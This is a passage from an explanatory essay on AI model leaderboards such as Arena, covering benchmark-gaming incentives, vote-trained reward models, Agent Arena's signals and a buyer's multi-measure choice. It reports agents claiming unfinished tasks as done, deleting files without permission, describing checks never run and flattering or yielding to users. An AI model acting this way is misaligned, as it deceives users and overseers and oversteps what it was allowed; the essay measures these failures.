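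Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 is stricter on some points. Arena now treats a score from private testing as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, however many versions the developer tried, though the policy sets no number of votes. A developer that wants a score on the day of an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model public within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. Models must also stay available for at least 30 days. Under these rules, Meta could not have kept a score for Maverick that came from a different version.

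Developers may still choose the best of many versions. They can test several at a time, subject to the site's capacity, and Arena gives them the results privately. They can withdraw an unreleased version before its test is finished, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also passes on users' conversations with unreleased models to help developers improve them. Willison had asked for disclosure of how many versions a developer tested, but the policy doesn't require it.

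### An arms race in theory

Rules like these deal with one tactic at a time. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) ask whether leaderboards create a contest with no stable outcome. In their mathematical model, each developer has an AI model with some underlying ability and can raise its score by putting effort into preparation that helps only on the benchmark. A developer's payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that effort. An outcome is stable if no developer could increase its payoff by changing only its own effort.

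Suppose developer A's model is slightly better than B's, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and B could overtake A by spending $1 million on preparation. If neither spends anything, B has a reason to start. A can then regain the lead with a little preparation, and the two keep responding to each other until catching up would cost B more than $10 million. B then does best to spend nothing. But that means A's spending is wasted, so A would rather stop too, and B can again take first place for $1 million.

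Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally. With ties broken against the weaker model, the only stable outcome is that nobody prepares and the models rank in order of ability. If even one developer could overtake the model above it for less than the higher place is worth, no stable outcome exists. They conclude that the main danger is endless spending on small advantages, more than a ranking that settles in the wrong order. The danger is greatest where scores are close and the reward jumps from one place to the next, as it does when only first place counts. Arena's text board has close scores at the top, and headlines and bets favour the leader.

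Under a proposed remedy called tune-before-test, the benchmark's organizers train every model on the same set of relevant examples before scoring it. This training has diminishing returns, so once all the models have had plenty, a developer gains little by adding more. Chen and colleagues tried this with five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. They estimated that changing it after 3,000 shared steps would take 384,668 more. That estimate relies on extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps they ran, so it is better evidence that the extra training needed rises steeply than of the exact amount.

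The remedy would be hard to apply on Arena. Chen and colleagues tested it on benchmarks with right answers. Arena would have to fine-tune closed models, which would require their developers' permission, and it would then rank versions that nobody can use. If the shared training used Arena's votes, all the models would become better at pleasing Arena's voters. That would make the contest fairer, but it wouldn't make votes a better measure of accuracy. The theory also simplifies by assuming that developers know one another's abilities exactly and that scores contain no random error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that shared training takes computing power and makes it harder to distinguish a model's existing ability from its capacity to adapt.

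A game with different assumptions gives a more hopeful result. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), developers divide their investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, to win as many comparisons as possible. Their models become alike if all the developers are good at improving the same things, but can stay different if each developer has its own strengths. In one example, each of two developers gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as the other would from investing in it, and each invests only in its own.

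Raman and colleagues studied data from Arena and from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers use many companies' models. They found that companies improved fastest in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular advantages. Top scores grew closer together, while usage spread across more companies. Competing for wins has therefore not made the models interchangeable. However, the game assumes that a company can win more votes only by building a more capable model, so it leaves out the tactics that worry Arena's critics.

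### Is pleasing voters a way of serving users?

Arena's defenders can object that most of this criticism faults developers for successfully giving users answers they prefer. A developer who keeps changing a model's answers until users prefer them isn't cheating, just as a baker isn't cheating by changing a recipe until customers prefer it. Goodhart's law applies only if the measure differs from the goal. If the goal is for users to like the answers they get, blind votes by users measure it directly, and the only remaining error is random error, which new votes remove.

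This objection has a good deal in its favour. A developer who studies real requests will find faults that no exam reveals, such as burying the answer in the fourth paragraph. On this view, the Cohere experiment is good news, because a small model that had lost three comparisons in four drew level with a respected rival after learning from real requests. Developers can target the alternative measures at least as easily, since a fixed test is easier to prepare for than live prompts. Singh and colleagues, who are among the critics, accept part of the case, saying in slides on their paper that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

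The objection doesn't cover scores that come from luck or belong to a version users can't get. It also holds only if Arena's voters want what other users want. Maverick is a difficult case for it, because Meta tuned one version to please voters and released another. If the tuning had made the model better for everyone, Meta would have had good reason to release the tuned version. Meta may have judged that programmers building products on Maverick wanted shorter and plainer answers than people chatting on a website. In that case, the tuned version served one group of users well, and the mistake was presenting its rank as a fact about a model meant for another group.

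The objection is weakest when voters can't tell whether an answer is good for them. Users who tried OpenAI's GPT-4o update liked it before OpenAI withdrew it. Arena's factuality audit found that models can become more popular without becoming more accurate, though it can't show that aiming at votes was the cause.

Suppose one developer gains 43 Arena points by making its model explain things more clearly, and another gains 43 by making its model agree with users more often. New votes would confirm both gains. Fact-checking would catch the second model when it agrees with false claims, but not when it flatters a user about a quarrel.

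## Using preference rankings alongside other measures

Votes and fact-checks can each expose faults that the other misses. The argument for using several measures starts from the idea that this is true of measures in general. Votes carry information that other tests lack, and different measures have different blind spots. A developer who can raise one score without improving its model will also find it harder to raise several at once. A reader who checks several measures should therefore misjudge models less often than one who checks only votes. Each step in this argument needs some qualification, especially the last.

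### What votes add and what they miss

Votes add information about people's preferences that AI judges miss when they compare answers. Arena compared AI judges with a reward model, a system trained on millions of votes to score each answer by how much people will like it. The reward model predicted people's choices 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this advantage may come from bias, since a system that learns how much voters like long answers will predict votes better without being any better at judging quality.

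The limits of preference rankings are most obvious when a user wants something harmful, because someone who asks for help with a scam is satisfied when the model provides it. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a preliminary safety ranking for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), Arena picked 735 requests that models should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. It ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models, without internet access, and had other models judge whether they helped. The tested models helped in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

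The MiniMax model helped with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If it had a 44.2% chance of helping on every run, whatever the request, it would have helped at least once with about 95% of them. The model must therefore refuse some requests fairly consistently, which a single average doesn't show.

A refusal test can mislead too, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. That model would do badly in preference votes. For the same reason, Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) argues that testers should evaluate an agent's capability and safety separately. An agent may finish a task but send private data to the wrong people, and another may avoid leaking a file only because it failed to open it.

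Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts. If its failures are random, it will complete the same task five times in a row only 59% of the time. If it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, it will succeed five times in a row on 90% of tasks. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, every model has a substantial gap between how often it succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time.

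Measures with different names can, however, overlap in what they measure. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a company could report progress on safety when its model has only become more capable. The paper also reports tests of 24 leading models on 904 scenarios, covering 37 kinds of behaviour such as honesty and resistance to manipulation. A single general factor explained much of the variation in the results. Adding ten more such tests to a ranking may therefore provide much less than ten new pieces of evidence.

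### How much harder several tests are to game

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first. They assumed that training on a task's questions gives the model a perfect score on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. They repeated the calculation for every model on two benchmarks, using four rules for turning task scores into a ranking.

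One rule ranks models by their mean score, and another ranks them by their median score. Mean win rate ranks them by the share of models they match or beat on each task, averaged over all tasks. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tasks. The table gives the number of tasks needed for the median model.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
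|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean is vulnerable because a large gain on one task can offset small deficits on many others. A model that averages 70% over 57 subjects trails a leader at 80% by 570 points in total. If training on a subject raises the model's score from 40% to 100%, it gains 60 points, so ten such subjects would be enough to overtake the leader. Under mean win rate, a perfect score on a subject counts for no more than a narrow first place, so the developer has to win many more subjects.

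Models near the top need less training to reach first place. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) would rank first under the mean if trained on five subjects or fewer. Under mean win rate, only one model (5%) would, and it must be the existing leader, which needs no training.

Using many tests therefore protects a ranking, but how much depends on the rule for combining their results. The most protective rule in the study, mean win rate, has the drawback that a model's result depends on which other models it is compared with. HELM switched from mean win rate to mean scores in 2025 partly for that reason. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of tasks to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for both benchmarks.

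The calculation treats each task as a separate obstacle. But a developer who has obtained the whole of MMLU can train on 57 subjects almost as easily as on 16, so the subjects of one exam may offer less protection than the same number of separate tests. A combination of an exam, live votes and private test cases is harder to prepare for, because no single leak covers all of them. The study didn't test such a combination, so this part of the argument rests on reasoning about which measures each tactic can affect. The study also assumes that training on leaked questions produces perfect scores, which favours the cheater, because leaked questions often help only partly and training on them can make a model worse at other things.

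### When a second signal is independent

Two measures are independent in the relevant sense if their errors have different causes. Correlation alone can't establish this, because measures that share an error also agree. Two thermometers in a house can agree because both follow the weather or because the same radiator makes both read too high.

Suppose three measures each put the worse of two models first 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong 10.4% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third measures add nothing. Measures can share mistakes because they use the same prompts, the same judges or the same training data.

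AutoEval, which Arena introduced on 30 July 2026, uses the reward model to rank a new model in under an hour, before people have had time to vote. Arena takes real prompts and answers from live battles, has the new model answer the same prompts, and scores both answers with the reward model. It then converts the difference between the two scores into a fraction of a vote, using the same formula that turns Bradley-Terry scores into win probabilities. For example, a new answer that scores 2.0 against an old one at 1.4 gets 65% of a vote. Arena combines these artificial votes with people's votes for the other models and computes the ranking as usual.

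To check the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation between AutoEval scores and live scores was above 0.98. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval ordered pairs of models correctly over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Many gaps at the top of the text board are smaller than that.

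AutoEval's correlation of 0.98 with votes makes it a very good forecast of votes, but also means it provides little information about anything else. If voters reward flattery, a reward model trained on their votes will reward it too, and a flattering model will score too high on both measures. A high AutoEval score in the first week followed by a high Arena score a month later is evidence that the forecast was right, but hardly any new evidence that the model is good.

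Developers who train a model on votes can raise both its live ranking and its score from a system trained on the same kind of votes. Arena (2026) reports that a training method built on five million of its votes, together with rewards for meeting written criteria, lifted the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image board. The images may well be better, but neither measure could show whether they are better in ways voters overlook.

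AutoEval can still reduce the error that comes from having few votes, because it can judge as many answers as Arena generates. Arena suggests using it to choose the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation, and labels the scores "AutoEval" until enough people have voted. AutoEval's errors also aren't identical to voters' errors, because tastes change and a new model may write in a style missing from the reward model's training data. These differences make it worse at predicting votes, but they don't help it correct voters' mistakes.

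### How Agent Arena measures work

Arena no longer relies only on votes. In Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, a user gives one agent a whole job, such as building a website or researching a report, and may work with it over many messages. The site picks the agent's model at random.

Choosing the model at random matters because users would otherwise give some models harder jobs than others. Suppose model A completes 80% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, while B completes 70% and 40%. If 80% of A's jobs are hard and 80% of B's are easy, A will complete 56% overall and B 64%, although A is better at both kinds. If the site assigns jobs at random and half of them are hard, A completes 65% and B 55%. The difference is then a fair estimate of the effect of changing the model. Arena calls this method causal tracing and plans to use it for other parts of an agent, such as its tools and instructions,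 by choosing each part independently at random.

Randomization controls which users get which model, but not who stays or gives feedback. Arena has found that people have longer sessions with some models than with others. If frustrated users leave without giving feedback, the results will understate their disapproval of a bad model. Arena may also switch models mid-session when a response is likely to fail. Crediting the first model for what followed would hide its failure.

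Since its revision of 18 November, Arena (2026) has averaged four signals with equal weight.

| Signal | What helps a model's score | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | The user's last click on a task approves the result | User |
| Praise vs complaint | The user's messages contain more praise than complaint | User |
| Steerability | The user rarely has to correct it, and corrections work at once | User |
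| Bash reliability | Few of its command-line instructions fail through its own mistake | Record of commands, read by an AI judge |

A fifth signal, which penalized calls to tools that don't exist, is no longer part of the index. Arena redefined two of the others in the autumn. Until 30 September, steerability covered only what a model did straight after a correction. A model that needed ten corrections and carried out eight of them properly scored 80%, while one that needed a single correction and missed it scored zero. Arena now judges every turn it can, so getting things right the first time counts. The command-line signal had a similar fault until 12 October, because it measured how fast a model recovered from errors and gave no credit for avoiding them. Many models changed places as a result. A signal taken from real work can therefore be as badly defined as an exam question.

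Three of the four signals, making up three quarters of the index, also depend on how the user reacts. An agent could gain on all three by flattering people or sounding sure of itself. It can even gain on steerability by giving way to a mistaken user. Arena observed in June that agents that push back usually sound firm but seldom hold their ground. The index uses much richer evidence than a single vote, but most of that evidence still comes from the same person's satisfaction.

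The signals rank models differently. On the Arena board for coding work on 22 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first for task completion with 1,346 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,338. On the combined index, Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 and Sonnet 5.5 was third with 1,329. If the index is a plain average of four scores on one scale, Fable 5.2 must average about 1,537 on the other three signals and Sonnet 5.5 about 1,323. A buyer who cares only about task completion has little reason to prefer Fable 5.2, which costs $33.11 for a typical task, compared with $8.38 for Sonnet 5.5.

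#### Failures the user doesn't see

An agent can please its user by reporting work it hasn't done. Arena's June analysis called this bluffing, and a user who believes the report may well press the approval button. The Alignment Index, a separate ranking that Arena launched on 8 October 2026, looks for three kinds of failure in the records of real sessions:

- Unauthorized action: the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed, for example by deleting files.
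- False attribution: it credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts, such as a permission the user never gave.
- Deceptive completion: it says a task is finished when it isn't.

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even leading models deleted files without permission and described checks they had never run.

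This index comes closer to an independent signal than another satisfaction score would, although it uses the same users and the same site. Deceptive completion can raise an agent's approval rate and lower its alignment score in the same session. Keeping the two measures separate also prevents a popular agent's high approval from offsetting its unauthorized deletions. The users and jobs sampled are still Arena's, so a hospital or a bank would have to measure separately how often an agent oversteps in its own systems.

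### Four ways to combine the results

Once several measures are available, somebody has to turn them into a choice. The table lists the main options.

| Method | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Every score, with no total | Which differences matter for the decision |
| Minimum thresholds | The models that pass every minimum | How far each one is above or below the line |
| Pareto frontier | The models that no other model beats on every count | How large the trade-offs are |
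| Composite index | One order | Weaknesses that other strengths make up for |

A profile loses the least information, but readers have to resolve any conflicts between the measures themselves. It also gives companies more results to choose from when they advertise, and with enough rows nearly every company leads one. A model's rank can vary widely between rows. On Arena in August, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each ranked more than twenty places lower for chat than for coding.

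Thresholds suit qualities that nothing else can make up for, such as giving safe dosage advice. However, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model passes. If the minimum is 96%, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 96% will pass about half the time, depending on which questions the test includes. Developers who know the minimum may also aim just above it.

The Pareto frontier requires no weights. A model is excluded only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On the November coding board, 15 of the 59 models with a reliable cost figure are on the frontier for performance and cost. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't, because Gemini 4 Neon scores higher (1,327 to 1,313) and costs less ($4.55 to $5.53 per task). But Sonnet 5.5 is on the frontier because it costs 22 cents less than Opus 5.5, although few buyers would accept a score 51 points lower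 to save that amount.

Adding measures also leaves more models on the frontier. Opus 5.5 at its "High" setting performs worse and costs more than Gemini 4 Neon, but it takes 9 minutes per task instead of 13, so including speed would put it back on the frontier. If the measures were unrelated, about 5 of 59 models would be on the frontier with two measures, 12 with three and 31 with five. Small differences also determine which models stay on the frontier, and Neon's score was still preliminary.

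A composite index always produces a result, but it again requires a choice of weights, and equal weights are also a choice. In Agent Arena's index, equal weights give the user's reactions three times the influence of the command-line record because three of its four signals come from the user.

### A buyer's choice

A service that answers patients' questions about medicines might want one model to draft its replies. Testing every model on the market would take its pharmacists months, so the service could start with the text ranking and keep only the models within 50 points of the leader, because a model 50 points behind would still win 43% of votes against the leader.

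In the next test, each model answers 400 questions whose answers the pharmacists have checked, and it must get at least 384 (96%) right. Models that pass take the last test, in which they reply to 200 past inquiries with the patients' names removed. The pharmacists read the replies without knowing which model wrote them and count those that could harm someone. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Arena score | Correct out of 400 | Harmful replies out of 200 |
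|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1520 | 368 | Not tested |
| B | 1512 | 390 | 7 |
| C | 1505 | 386 | 2 |
| D | 1490 | 392 | 0 |
| E | 1478 | 385 | 1 |
| F | 1440 | Not tested | Not tested |

Model A, the users' favourite, fails the accuracy test with a score of 92%. E passes by one question, but the margin of error at that level is about two percentage points, so its true accuracy might be below the minimum. B does well on the prepared questions but badly on the real inquiries, perhaps because patients leave out details that an exam question would include. The buyer would have missed B's failure by checking only accuracy.

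The buyer chooses D. Its lead over C and E in the last test could be luck, so the pharmacists should read those models' three harmful replies to judge how serious they were before ruling either model out. Telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday is more serious than forgetting to mention drowsiness. D's clean record doesn't prove that it is safe, because a model that gives harmful replies 1.5% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of giving none in 200 cases. The service also needs a pharmacist to review replies after launch.

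The weakness of this procedure is that F might have answered 398 questions correctly. Votes correlate only weakly with factual accuracy, so they are a poor way to find the most accurate model, and the buyer used them first only because they were free. If an automated check of the 400 answers is cheap, it makes more sense to run it on every affordable model, then use votes to choose among those that pass. Votes are still worth including because patients are more likely to read and follow an answer they find clear.

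The three tests also have fairly separate weaknesses. Developers can tune models to appeal to Arena's voters, and they may have seen questions like the pharmacists' 400 questions, but they can't have trained on inquiries that the service has never shared.

### Do people need one number?

A practical objection to using several measures is that a table of scores is hard to act on. A company signing a contract has to choose one model, an app needs one default, and a busy person looks at only one column. Extra measures may even make decisions worse, because people can pick whichever one supports the model they already wanted.

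A buyer still has to choose one model, but can do so with a rule that uses several measures, as the medical buyer did. A company that writes birthday speeches could start from the same table, skip the tests for accuracy and harm, and reasonably choose A. No single published number could have led both buyers to the right model. Software that picks a model automatically can also follow a rule, for example by discarding every model below a set accuracy and choosing the cheapest of the rest.

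Buyers may pick measures that suit a favourite model, and they can bias index weights as easily as thresholds. They can guard against this by writing down their minimums before they see any scores. For small decisions, a preference ranking is enough. Someone who wants help with one birthday speech can take any model near the top of the text leaderboard, since testing several would take more effort than a slightly better speech is worth.

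The Arena coding page recommends three models above its full ranking: Claude Fable 5.2 for the highest performance, Gemini 4 Carbon for everyday use at "1/10th the price", and GPT-6.1 Terra, at its medium setting, at "1/100th the price". Based on the costs listed on the same page, the two cheaper models actually cost about 1/15 and 1/150 as much as Claude Fable 5.2.
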